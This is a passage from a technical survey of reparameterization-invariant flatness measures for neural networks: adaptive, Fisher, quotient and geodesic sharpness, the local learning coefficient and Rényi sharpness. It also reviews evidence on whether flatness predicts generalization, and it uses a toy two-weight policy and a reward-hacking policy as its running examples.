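To prove invariance, let $A$ be a diagonal matrix of positive factors that rescales the weights without changing the loss. At the rescaled weights, the measure maximizes $L(A\theta + \delta)$ subject to $\|T_{A\theta}^{-1}\delta\| \le r$. Substituting $\delta = A\delta'$ turns the loss into $L(A(\theta + \delta'))$, which equals $L(\theta + \delta')$ because $A$ leaves the loss unchanged. Since $T_{A\theta} = A\,T_\theta$, the constraint becomes $\|T_\theta^{-1}\delta'\| \le r$. This is the maximization problem at the original weights, so the maximum is the same.

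In the two-weight policy, the mean action is $w_1w_2$ and the return starts to fall once the action has moved by 0.5. Changing the weights by fractions $a$ and $b$ changes the action by about $w_1w_2(a + b)$, which is $a + b$ at both $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. The adaptive flat radius is therefore about 0.35 at both points, whereas the raw radius was 0.35 at $(1, 1)$ and 0.05 at $(10, 0.1)$. For the hack at an action of $-1$, the return starts to fall after a shift of only 0.1, so its adaptive radius is 0.07 however its weights are scaled, and it no longer looks flatter than the honest policy.

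Training on adaptive sharpness takes little more computation than SAM. To first order, the worst shift is $r\,T_\theta^2\nabla L / \|T_\theta \nabla L\|$, so each update needs the same two gradients as SAM, plus some multiplication by the weights.

Under adaptive sharpness, a weight of exactly zero can't move, however sensitive the network is to it. For numerical stability, Kwon and colleagues add a small constant $\eta$ to every entry of $T_\theta$, which breaks exact invariance. With $\eta = 0.01$, the radius is 0.350 at $(1, 1)$ and 0.336 at $(10, 0.1)$, but only 0.045 at $(1000, 0.001)$. The bound they prove on test error also contains the raw length of the weights divided by $\eta$, so it isn't invariant even where the measure almost is.

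Adaptive sharpness also corrects only for rescalings, and a transformer has many other symmetries. Suppose an attention head has two value weights, $(1, 0)$, and two output weights, $(1, 0)$, and the mean action is the sum of their products, which is 1. Rotating both pairs by 45 degrees turns each into $(0.71, 0.71)$ and leaves the action unchanged. The raw flat radius stays at 0.35, because rotations preserve distance, but the adaptive radius rises from 0.35 to 0.5. Scaling by individual weights therefore removes the dependence on rescaling but adds a dependence on rotation.

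Other measures use one scale for a group of weights. Kwon and colleagues also define a version with one scale for each convolutional filter, a block of weights that a network applies across an image. Normalized flatness, which Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses one for each node of the network. Kwon and colleagues point out that this measure is valid only where the gradient is zero, and that computing the node scales with a special matrix decomposition could slow training considerably. A single scale for a whole layer would take less computation, but it doesn't cancel rescalings that give each hidden unit its own factor.

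Relative flatness, from Petzka and colleagues in 2021, multiplies the curvature by the size of the weights instead of changing the region. For one layer whose neurons have weight vectors $\theta_i$, it is

$$\sum_{i,j} \langle \theta_i, \theta_j\rangle\, \mathrm{tr}(H_{ij}),$$

where $H_{ij}$ is the block of the Hessian for neurons $i$ and $j$. To apply it to the two-weight policy, replace the flat plateau in the return with a smooth peak, $-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - 1)^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean action. The curvature in $w_1$ is then $w_2^2$, so relative flatness for the first layer is $w_1^2w_2^2 = 1$ at both points. It needs the Hessian of only one layer, but for the same reason it can miss sharpness in the others.

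A weaker remedy combines raw sharpness with the norm of the weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies an idealized learner that minimizes the loss, the sharpness and the norm together, on the grounds that a rescaling that lowers either the sharpness or the norm often raises the other. This happens in weight normalization, where lengthening the direction vector raises its squared norm and lowers the curvature by the same factor. In the two-weight policy, however, the trace of the Hessian and the squared norm are both $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, so they rise together. The combined penalty would favour the balanced weights $(1, 1)$, but it would still assign different values to different weights that produce the same policy.

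### Measuring distance by the change in the policy

The Fisher information matrix gives a definition of distance that doesn't depend on the structure of the network. For a policy, it is

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)^\top\Big],$$

and for a small shift $\delta$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta+\delta}\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F(\theta)\,\delta.$$

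A shift is small in this sense if it barely changes the probabilities of the policy's actions. Fisher SAM uses this distance in place of SAM's ball and looks for the worst loss among shifts with $\delta^\top F\delta \le r^2$.

Two sets of weights that define the same policy have the same KL divergence from any third policy, so this measure survives rescaling and changes of coordinates. If the two-weight policy has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, moving the mean action by $\Delta$ gives a KL divergence of $\Delta^2/(2 \times 0.5^2)$. The return starts to fall at a divergence of 0.5, whether the weights are $(1, 1)$ or $(10, 0.1)$. With the same noise, the hack starts to lose reward at a divergence of 0.02.

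Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, use the Fisher matrix to correct the curvature. Their measure is

$$S_R(\theta) = \mathrm{tr}\big(F(\theta)^{-1} H(\theta)\big),$$

the trace of the Hessian after dividing out the sensitivity of the outputs. They credit Jang and colleagues with an earlier sharpness measure based on the Fisher matrix, from 2022, which was also invariant and which Jang and colleagues used as a training regularizer.

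For text, the Fisher matrix has the practical advantage of needing only the probabilities of the responses, not a distance between them. However, the Fisher distance depends on how random the policy is. If the noise in the two-weight policy falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the return drops at a divergence of 12.5 instead of 0.5, even though the policy tolerates the same shift in its mean action. Reinforcement learning often makes policies less random, so a policy could look steadily flatter by this measure without becoming more robust.

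In supervised learning, the Fisher correction can also remove too much. When a classifier's predicted probabilities match the true ones, the Hessian of its expected log loss equals the Fisher matrix. Every nonzero eigenvalue of $F^{-1}H$ is then 1, so $S_R$ only counts the directions in weight space that affect the outputs. This equality does not generally hold for the return, because its curvature depends on the reward. For the smooth peak above, the corrected curvature is the squared standard deviation of the noise.

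### Invariance under any metric

The Fisher matrix is a metric, a rule that assigns a length $\sqrt{\delta^\top G(\theta)\,\delta}$ to each small shift $\delta$ in the parameters $\theta$. Ordinary distance uses the identity matrix for $G$. Kristiadi and colleagues show that any metric gives an invariant curvature if it transforms correctly when the coordinates change.

Let $K$ be the matrix of derivatives of the old coordinates with respect to the new ones. At a minimum, the Hessian becomes $K^\top H K$. A shift has to keep its length when the coordinates change, so the metric becomes $K^\top G K$. Combining the two gives

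$$(K^\top G K)^{-1}(K^\top H K) = K^{-1}\big(G^{-1}H\big)K.$$

The matrix on the right has the same eigenvalues as $G^{-1}H$, and therefore the same trace and determinant. In their example, the loss is $\theta^2$ for each weight, so the curvature is 2. Describing the weights by $\psi = 3\theta$ lowers the curvature to 2/9, but the metric also falls from 1 to 1/9, so their ratio is still 2. Automatic differentiation software transforms the Hessian correctly but doesn't transform the metric, so an identity metric stays the identity, without warning, when it should become 1/9 of the identity.

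The same reasoning gives an invariant version of the squared gradient norm, which gradient regularization penalizes. This version is $\nabla J^\top G^{-1}\nabla J$, and unlike the curvature formula, it needs no correction away from a maximum.

For the two-weight policy with the smooth peak, the raw trace of the Hessian is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and about 100 at $(10, 0.1)$. Suppose we treat the second point as a new description of the first, with $\psi_1 = 10w_1$ and $\psi_2 = 0.1w_2$. The identity metric becomes $\mathrm{diag}(0.01, 100)$, and

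$$G^{-1}H = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 1 \\ 1 & 100\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 100 \\ 0.01 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

whose trace is 2. But this works only if we know that the weights used to be $(1, 1)$. Someone who received the weights $(10, 0.1)$ without that history would use the identity metric and get 100. Both calculations follow the rules. They differ in which coordinates they treat as having ordinary distance.

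A symmetry moves the weights within one set of coordinates, so a flatness measure survives it only if the metric varies from point to point in the right way. The Fisher matrix varies this way automatically because it depends on the outputs. For rescalings, the metric $\mathrm{diag}(1/\theta_1^2, \dots, 1/\theta_k^2)$, which underlies adaptive sharpness, also varies this way, but the identity matrix does not.

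Invariance is therefore easy to get and isn't enough to decide which metric to use. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that the Fisher matrix's invariance is not a good reason to prefer it, since other metrics are also invariant. The choice matters because invariant measures can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose policy A has a mean action of 5, noise of 0.5 and a return that falls once the mean action moves by 0.5. Policy B has a mean action of 0.5, noise of 0.05 and a return that falls after a move of 0.1. Policy A tolerates a larger change in mean action, but B tolerates a larger change relative to its noise.

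| Measure of tolerance | Policy A | Policy B | Flatter policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the mean action | 0.5 | 0.1 | A |
| Adaptive flat radius | 0.07 | 0.14 | B |
| KL divergence | 0.5 | 2.0 | B |

Rescaling either policy's weights changes none of these numbers. Policy B does better on the adaptive radius because its tolerance is larger relative to its action, and on the KL divergence because its tolerance is larger relative to its noise. But if the robot will face disturbances of about 0.3 in its actions, policy A is more robust.

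The same disagreement appears in real networks. On CIFAR-10, Ahmed and colleagues found that the Adam optimizer reached a minimum with a larger raw trace than ordinary gradient descent (1,158 against 826) but a smaller Fisher-based sharpness (about 227,000 against 386,000). Kristiadi and colleagues compared the same two optimizers using the metric implicit in each one's updates and found that Adam's minima were much sharper.

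The case for the Fisher matrix doesn't rest only on invariance under reparameterization. Ahmed and colleagues cite a theorem by Čencov, which states that the Fisher matrix is the only metric on probability distributions that stays the same when one replaces the data with a summary that keeps all the relevant information. This makes it a natural measure of how different two distributions are, but the theorem doesn't involve reward. To detect reward hacking, a metric would have to assign a small size to changes that leave the true reward nearly the same and a large size to changes that don't. Neither the percentage change in a weight nor the KL divergence does this in general.

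### Singular Fisher matrices and damping

The Fisher matrix also has a technical problem, because $F^{-1}$ usually doesn't exist for a neural network. In the two-weight policy with noise $\sigma$,

$$F = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & w_1w_2 \\ w_1w_2 & w_1^2\end{pmatrix},$$

which has a determinant of zero. Moving the weights in the direction $(w_1, -w_2)$ leaves their product unchanged to first order, so the policy doesn't change and the Fisher length of the move is zero. Each rescaling symmetry of a network adds such a direction, and so do the symmetries of attention. Estimation adds more, because a Fisher matrix computed from the gradients of 1,000 sampled responses has at most 1,000 nonzero eigenvalues, however many weights the model has.

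The theoretical remedy is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix only in directions that change the policy. Kristiadi and colleagues note that researchers use it mostly in theoretical work. In practice they use damping, which means adding a multiple of the identity matrix and inverting $F + \lambda I$. The identity matrix measures raw distance, so damping brings back some of the dependence that the Fisher matrix was meant to remove. With $\sigma = 1$ and the smooth peak, the corrected trace $\mathrm{tr}\big((F + \lambda I)^{-1}H\big)$ is as follows:

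| Damping $\lambda$ | Weights $(1, 1)$ | Weights $(10, 0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pseudoinverse) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Light damping does almost no harm here, but heavy damping turns the measure into the raw trace divided by $\lambda$. Damping is heavy when $\lambda$ is large relative to the entries in $F$, which can differ enormously between weights in a large model.

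A full Fisher matrix for a network with a billion weights would have $10^{18}$ entries, so practical estimates also leave most of it out. Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal and compute

$$\hat S_R = \sum_i \frac{H_{ii}}{F_{ii} + \lambda}.$$

They acknowledge that this estimate is not invariant. When they rescaled a trained network's layers, the raw trace rose dramatically, and $\hat S_R$ also changed, though much less. They attribute this change to re-estimating the diagonal at the new weights. But rescaling a weight by $\alpha$ divides both $H_{ii}$ and $F_{ii}$ by $\alpha^2$, so their ratio should stay the same. Kristiadi and colleagues likewise note that the diagonal transforms correctly when each weight changes separately. The damping, together with sampling noise, is a likelier cause. The diagonal does not transform correctly under changes that mix weights, such as the invertible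 matrices in attention.

The estimate may also have added little information to the raw trace. On MNIST, the average $\hat S_R$ was 388, 12,285 and 71,656 for three batch sizes, and the raw trace was 0.8, 24.6 and 143.7. The ratio is close to 500 each time, so the two measures rank these networks identically. Ahmed and colleagues attribute a similar proportionality on CIFAR-10 to a Fisher matrix that is roughly uniform across weights. Damping much larger than most of the Fisher entries would produce the same pattern.

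They suggest that exact invariance would require a more structured estimate such as K-FAC, which approximates each layer's block of the matrix as a product of two smaller matrices. But Kristiadi and colleagues point out that K-FAC is invariant only under a restricted class of reparameterizations, so it would only reduce the problem.

### Removing the symmetries

Another approach is to treat all equivalent sets of weights as a single point. The resulting space is called a quotient, and each point in it represents one function. For the two-weight policy with positive weights, each curve on which $w_1w_2$ is constant becomes a point, so the quotient is a line of possible mean actions. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ have the same product, so they are the same point in the quotient.

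Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, defines quotient flatness as the trace of the Hessian on this space:

$$\mathrm{Flat}^Q([\theta]) = \mathrm{tr}_{g}\big(\mathrm{Hess}\,\bar L([\theta])\big).$$

Here $[\theta]$ is the set of weights equivalent to $\theta$, $\bar L$ is the loss as a function of that set, and $g$ is a metric on the quotient. For a network that fits its training labels exactly under squared-error loss, Miyagawa proves that this quantity equals the average squared length of the gradients of the network's outputs.

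The paper uses this result to connect flatness to robustness. Let $\Lambda$ be the norm of the first layer's weights, $\rho$ the length of the shortest training input, and $C$ a constant that relates gradients in the quotient to gradients in the first layer. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 \le \frac{\Lambda^2C^2}{\rho^2}\,\mathrm{Flat}^Q([\theta]),$$

so a network that is flat in the quotient can't be very sensitive to small changes in its training inputs, as long as the constants are moderate. Both $\Lambda$ and $C$ depend on which set of weights represents the function, however. And the result concerns a network's sensitivity to its inputs, whereas reward hacking concerns the reward's sensitivity to the network's outputs.

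Miyagawa also shows that stochastic gradient descent on the quotient favours flat solutions. If it is stable at a solution with learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$, then $\mathrm{Flat}^Q \le 2B/\eta$. In a test with a network of 10 hidden units and 25 training examples, all 11 stable combinations of learning rate and batch size satisfied the bound. The theorem assumes that training follows the gradient under the metric $g$, whereas ordinary training follows the raw gradient in the weights.

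The method requires the group of symmetries to act freely, which means that no rescaling except multiplication by 1 leaves a point unchanged. This fails for a hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. The action must also be proper, which rules out separate curves of equivalent weights that come arbitrarily close to each other near the same points. Miyagawa restricts the theory to weights that meet both conditions. The squared-error identity also has no direct counterpart for a return, although the definition as a Hessian trace still applies.

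Removing the symmetries doesn't determine the metric either, and Miyagawa leaves the metric $g$ unspecified. If the return has curvature $c$ at a mean action of $\mu$, quotient flatness is $c$ when the metric measures the action in its own units, $c\mu^2$ when it measures percentage change, and $c\sigma^2$ when it uses the Fisher distance.

One natural choice is to measure how much the network's outputs change on a fixed set of inputs. This measure is degenerate on the weights because movement along the symmetries has zero length. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* proves that, for the networks it studies, it becomes a genuine metric on the quotient, which removes those directions. Estimating curvature stably in this metric remains an open problem for general networks. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* handles the same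 degeneracy in transformers by using ordinary distance in weight space to separate movement along the symmetries from movement that changes the function.

da Silva and colleagues apply the quotient idea to attention. Their geodesic sharpness is the worst loss within a given distance along geodesics, which are the shortest paths under a metric that accounts for the symmetries. Computing geodesics exactly is impractical in a large network, so they use approximations. The simplest approximation, a straight line, gives back adaptive sharpness. The difference is visible in the two-weight policy. A straight-line shift multiplies each weight by $1 + a$, while a geodesic under the percentage metric multiplies it by $e^a$. Without the first-order approximation used earlier, the adaptive flat radius is 0.32 and the geodesic radius is 0.29, and both are the same for all equivalent weights.

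### The local learning coefficient

All the measures so far depend on a metric or a scale for the weights. The local learning coefficient (LLC) avoids this by ignoring the size of the low-loss region and measuring only how fast the region shrinks. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of weights near a minimum whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of it. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero,

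$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC and $m$ is a positive whole number, often 1. When $m = 1$, halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so specifying weights that meet the stricter tolerance takes $\lambda$ more bits.

If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the low-loss region is a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. In general, a minimum that curves upwards in all $d$ directions has $\lambda = d/2$. If the loss is $w_1^2w_2^4$, the region extends along both axes and shrinks much more slowly as $\epsilon$ falls, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Neural networks usually have many directions that leave the loss unchanged, so their coefficients are well below $d/2$.

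The proof of invariance uses the fact that a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse can stretch volumes only by limited amounts. If the stretching factor near the minimum lies between $c_1$ and $c_2$, the new volume $\tilde V$ satisfies

$$c_1V(\epsilon) \le \tilde V(\epsilon) \le c_2V(\epsilon).$$

Multiplying the volume by a constant doesn't change $\lambda$, the exponent that describes how the volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero. Function-preserving rescaling multiplies the volume by a constant, so it doesn't change the LLC. The limit is essential because rescaling does change the volume at any fixed tolerance.

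In the two-weight policy with the smooth peak, the low-loss region is a thin strip around the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$. Its width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so the LLC is 1/2 at both $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. But the LLC is also 1/2 for a peak that is a hundred times more curved, because the extra curvature only changes the constant $c$. It is 1/2 for both the gentle and steep valleys, with curvatures of 1 and 100, too. A hack on a narrow peak can therefore have the same LLC as an honest policy on a broad one. The LLC depends on how many directions are degenerate and how strongly, but not on how wide the optimum is in the other directions.

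The LLC can still depend on how one writes the model. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight between 0 and 1 that mixes two functions,

$$f(x, w) = w^8f_1(x) + (1 - w^8)f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ is simple and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. When $f_1$ is the correct function, the LLC is 1/2, but when $f_2$ is correct it is 1/16, so this model treats the lookup table as the simpler of the two. Replacing $w^8$ with a new weight $u$ would give both functions an LLC of 1/2. The proof doesn't rule this out, because the inverse, $w = u^{1/8}$, is infinitely steep at zero.

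Even within one network, the same policy can have two different local learning coefficients (LLCs). Suppose one linear hidden unit with incoming weight $b$ controls two joints, with mean actions $ba_1$ and $ba_2$, and the best action for both joints is zero. The network produces this policy both at $b = 0$, $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ and at $b = 1$, $a_1 = a_2 = 0$. Near the first point, the loss increases only if $b$ moves away from zero, so the LLC is 1/2. Near the second, it increases if either $a_1$ or $a_2$ moves away from zero, so the LLC is 1. No smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss maps one point to the other, so the invariance theorem doesn't apply.

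Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near the minimum and estimate

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_w\big[L_n(w)\big] - L_n(w^*)\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $L_n$ is the training loss and $w^*$ is the trained network. The sampler takes noisy gradient steps and includes a pull towards $w^*$. In deep linear networks, where theory gives the true coefficient, the estimates were accurate for models with up to 100 million weights. For other networks, the true values are unknown, and Lau and colleagues rely on comparisons between similar models.

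The pull towards $w^*$ uses ordinary distance in weight space, so a practical estimate isn't guaranteed to be invariant. Lau and colleagues leave to future work the exact conditions under which the pull doesn't distort the coefficient. Sampling can also take many passes through the data, according to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a related measure that needs only a few samples. This measure estimates the volume of nearby weights whose outputs stay within a fixed KL divergence of the trained network's, so it also works far from a minimum. But unlike the exponent, a volume at a fixed tolerance isn't invariant under reparameterization.

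Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the coefficient to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own:

$$G(\theta) = J_{\max} - J(\theta).$$

The LLC at an optimal policy then describes how fast the volume of nearby weights within the permitted regret shrinks as that limit falls. It remains invariant under the same reparameterizations as before, because the volume argument doesn't require $L$ to be a prediction error.

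What needs new work is the link to learning. In supervised learning, the LLC determines how a Bayesian learner weighs accuracy against simplicity. Elliott and colleagues define a similar idealized learner for rewards, which gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to $e^{-nG_n(\theta)}$ times a prior, where $G_n$ is the regret estimated from $n$ episodes. They prove that the learner prefers regions with a low value of

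$$n\,G_n(\theta^*) + \lambda \log n.$$

For small $n$, the learner can prefer a policy with higher regret if its coefficient is lower. For example, it prefers a policy with regret 0.01 higher and a coefficient 5 lower until about 4,200 episodes. In a gridworld experiment, the estimated coefficient rose as regret fell, as the theory predicts, but it also drifted while the policy barely changed.

The proof assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds if the environment is deterministic and some setting of the weights gives an optimal policy. Generating text is deterministic in this sense, because each chosen word is added to the response. But a language model gives every response some probability, so with finite weights it can only approach a policy that always gives the single best response. The link between this theory and the gradient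 methods used to train policies is also unproved.

### What each measure treats as a small change

| Measure | Changes it survives | What counts as a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flatness | Rotations and reordering of neurons | A fixed distance in weight space |
| Adaptive sharpness | Rescaling, exactly only without the stability constant | A fixed percentage of each weight |
| Normalized and relative flatness | Rescaling of neurons or layers | A shift in proportion to the weights of a node or layer |
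| Fisher sharpness, exact | All symmetries and smooth changes of coordinates | A fixed KL divergence between policies |
| Fisher sharpness, damped and diagonal | Rescaling, approximately | A mixture of output change and raw distance |
| Eigenvalues of $G^{-1}H$ | Smooth changes of coordinates, if the metric changes too | Whatever the chosen metric makes short |
| Quotient and geodesic sharpness | The symmetries removed, and smooth changes of coordinates | A short distance between functions, under a chosen metric |
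| Local learning coefficient | Smooth changes with a smooth inverse | No fixed size, since the tolerance shrinks to zero |

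## The doubt that invariant flatness predicts generalization

Making a measure of flatness invariant removes one reason to distrust it, but doesn't show that it predicts anything. Most tests of its predictive value come from supervised learning and measure whether flatter networks make fewer errors on new data. Jiang and colleagues found in 2020 that sharpness correlated strongly with generalization across many small image classifiers, and Kwon and colleagues reported a better correlation for adaptive sharpness than for raw sharpness. But these experiments used small datasets such as CIFAR-10. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger transformers and datasets, and most of the correlation disappeared.

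### Tests on larger transformers

They tested two hypotheses. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates highly with error, which would suggest a causal link. The weak hypothesis is only that the flattest models do well, so flatness might be sufficient for good performance but not necessary. The case for gradient regularization depends on something like the weak hypothesis, since it requires only that flat maxima are good.

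To compare $M$ models with test errors $t_i$ and sharpness values $s_i$, they used the Kendall rank correlation:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}(t_i-t_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(s_i-s_j)$$

The rank correlation equals 1 if the flatter model in every pair has the lower error, and $-1$ if it always has the higher error. A value of 0.46 means that the flatter model has the lower error in 73% of pairs. The comparisons included only models with the same architecture and the same training examples, which is a less demanding test than earlier studies used.

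Their main measure was worst-case adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move by up to a small percentage of its own size. They computed it with and without logit normalization, which divides a classifier's raw outputs by their standard deviation so that the scale of the outputs doesn't affect sharpness.

The first group was 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large image collection. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The second was 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned pictures, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. The third was 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seeds.

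They also tested the models on shifted data, which differ systematically from the training data. ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions of objects, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. HANS contains sentence pairs for which shortcuts, such as looking for shared words, give the wrong answer.

| Models | Test data | $\tau$ with logit normalization | $\tau$ without |
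|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | ImageNet | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| Vision transformers | ImageNet-R | 0.09 | −0.27 |
| Vision transformers | ImageNet-A | −0.07 | −0.41 |
| CLIP | ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| CLIP | ImageNet-R | −0.39 | −0.51 |
| CLIP | ImageNet-A | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| BERT | MNLI | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| BERT | HANS, shared words | −0.09 | −0.24 |

On the original test data, the correlations are close to zero or negative, apart from a weak 0.20 for CLIP. On shifted data, sharper models often did better. Without logit normalization, the sharper of two CLIP models made fewer errors on ImageNet-A in 79% of pairs. The copies of BERT all did about equally well on MNLI, but their accuracy on the shared-words part of HANS ranged from 5% to 55%. Sharpness barely helped to identify which copies had learned the shortcut.

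Average-case adaptive sharpness, which uses random shifts in place of the worst one, did better. With logit normalization, its correlation with ImageNet error was between 0.42 and 0.46 for the vision transformers trained from scratch, and the correlation was also positive on all the shifted image sets. But for vision transformers pretrained on a larger image collection, the same measure gave correlations between −0.11 and −0.25, so someone choosing a measure in advance would have had no reason to trust it. The weak hypothesis also failed, because the flattest models were not reliably among the best.

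### Why the correlation depends on the setting

Andriushchenko and colleagues considered whether transformers, large datasets or incomplete training could explain these results. They trained 200 convolutional networks (ResNets) and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations to the training images), flatter networks had lower test error. But when they pooled all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was only 0.30 with logit normalization and −0.36 without it. For the vision transformers it was as low as −0.68.

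Invariance didn't help predict the ResNets' test error. Raw average-case sharpness had a weak positive correlation with test error, between 0.14 and 0.28 depending on the size of the shifts. Adaptive sharpness without logit normalization had a negative correlation, between −0.31 and −0.50.

The correlation probably changes sign because of the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Higher learning rates led to flatter networks. For a ResNet trained from scratch, a high learning rate also tends to improve test accuracy, so flatness and accuracy rise together. When fine-tuning CLIP, a high learning rate damages the general features learned in pretraining, so the flatter models do worse on shifted data. Sharpness therefore partly reflects the learning rate, whose effect on accuracy depends on the task.

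The right measure can also depend on the data. One example is a linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights, $\beta_i = u_iv_i$, like many copies of the two-weight policy side by side. For uncorrelated inputs of equal scale, several invariant sharpness measures reduce to simple functions of the coefficients, up to constant factors. The table compares two possible solutions with four coefficients each.

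| Invariant measure | Equals | $(3,0,0,0)$ | $(1,1,1,1)$ | Flatter solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average case, scaled to balance each pair of weights | $\sum_i \lvert\beta_i\rvert$ | 3 | 4 | $(3,0,0,0)$ |
| Average case, each weight scaled by its own size | $\sum_i \beta_i^2$ | 9 | 4 | $(1,1,1,1)$ |
| Worst case, scaled to balance each pair of weights | $\max_i \lvert\beta_i\rvert$ | 3 | 1 | $(1,1,1,1)$ |

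If only a few inputs matter, a solution with mostly zero coefficients is likely to do better on new data, and only the first measure favours it. If all the inputs matter equally, the other two measures are better guides. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such models on a task with 200 true coefficients, 90% of them zero. The first measure correlated at about 0.8 with test loss, while average-case and worst-case sharpness could rank the models in opposite orders. They knew which property of the solution mattered in this task and could choose the measure to match, but nobody knows the corresponding property for a transformer trained on real images or text.

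### Sharpness and the function a network learns

Another explanation is that some good functions are inherently sharp. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) argue that sharpness reflects how complex or tightly constrained the learned function is, and is not necessarily a fault.

They first trained small networks to separate two concentric circles of points and moved the circles closer together in steps. Every network classified all the test points correctly at every distance. Yet two measures that survive rescaling, relative flatness and the Fisher-Rao norm (roughly the length of the weight vector in the Fisher metric), rose as the gap between the circles narrowed, indicating sharper minima. The narrower gap required a more precise boundary, which small changes to the weights were more likely to disturb. Memorizing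 random labels also made networks sharper, so a sharp minimum could indicate either memorization or a correct solution that requires a precise boundary.

They then trained image classifiers with and without common regularizers. In each comparison the networks started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order, and each result is an average over ten such starts. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with higher values of both measures meaning sharper:

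| Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 72.0% | 58.6% | 0.03 | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 68.8% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

The flattest networks were the least accurate, and even SAM, which is supposed to find flat minima, made the networks sharper by both measures. The pattern isn't universal, since on TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered the Fisher-Rao norm.

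Sharper networks don't reliably generalize better either. When Mason-Williams and colleagues varied the radius of SAM's search, a radius of 0.25 gave sharp networks with 83.5% test accuracy. Doubling the radius raised the Fisher-Rao norm further but cut accuracy to 62.9%. The smallest radius gave networks that were flatter and slightly more accurate than those trained without SAM.

Some of the increase in sharpness may have little to do with the function's complexity. The unregularized networks fitted their training images perfectly, while those trained with augmentation and SAM reached about 98% training accuracy. The usual classification loss becomes flatter as a network grows more confident in correct answers, and these measures don't normalize the logits. A similar problem affects an experiment in which networks trained on random CIFAR-10 labels had a Fisher-Rao norm thousands of times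 higher than normal. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured the norm on the original labels, but the networks were not at a minimum for those labels. They say that the causal relationship between training method, learned function and sharpness remains unresolved.

### Rényi sharpness

Others think the problem lies with the existing measures. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, propose measuring how unevenly the curvature is spread over different directions. They divide the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of one layer's Hessian by their sum and compute

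$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number other than 1 that determines how much the largest eigenvalues count. This is the negative of the Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability distribution is spread. Rescaling a whole layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, which cancels in $p_i$.

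The invariance doesn't extend to rescaling individual hidden units. Suppose a layer has two units, each with one incoming weight, and both weights have curvature 1 and don't interact. With $\alpha = 2$, $S_\alpha$ is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$, the lowest possible value. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but it changes the curvatures to 0.01 and 1 and raises $S_\alpha$ to about $-0.02$.

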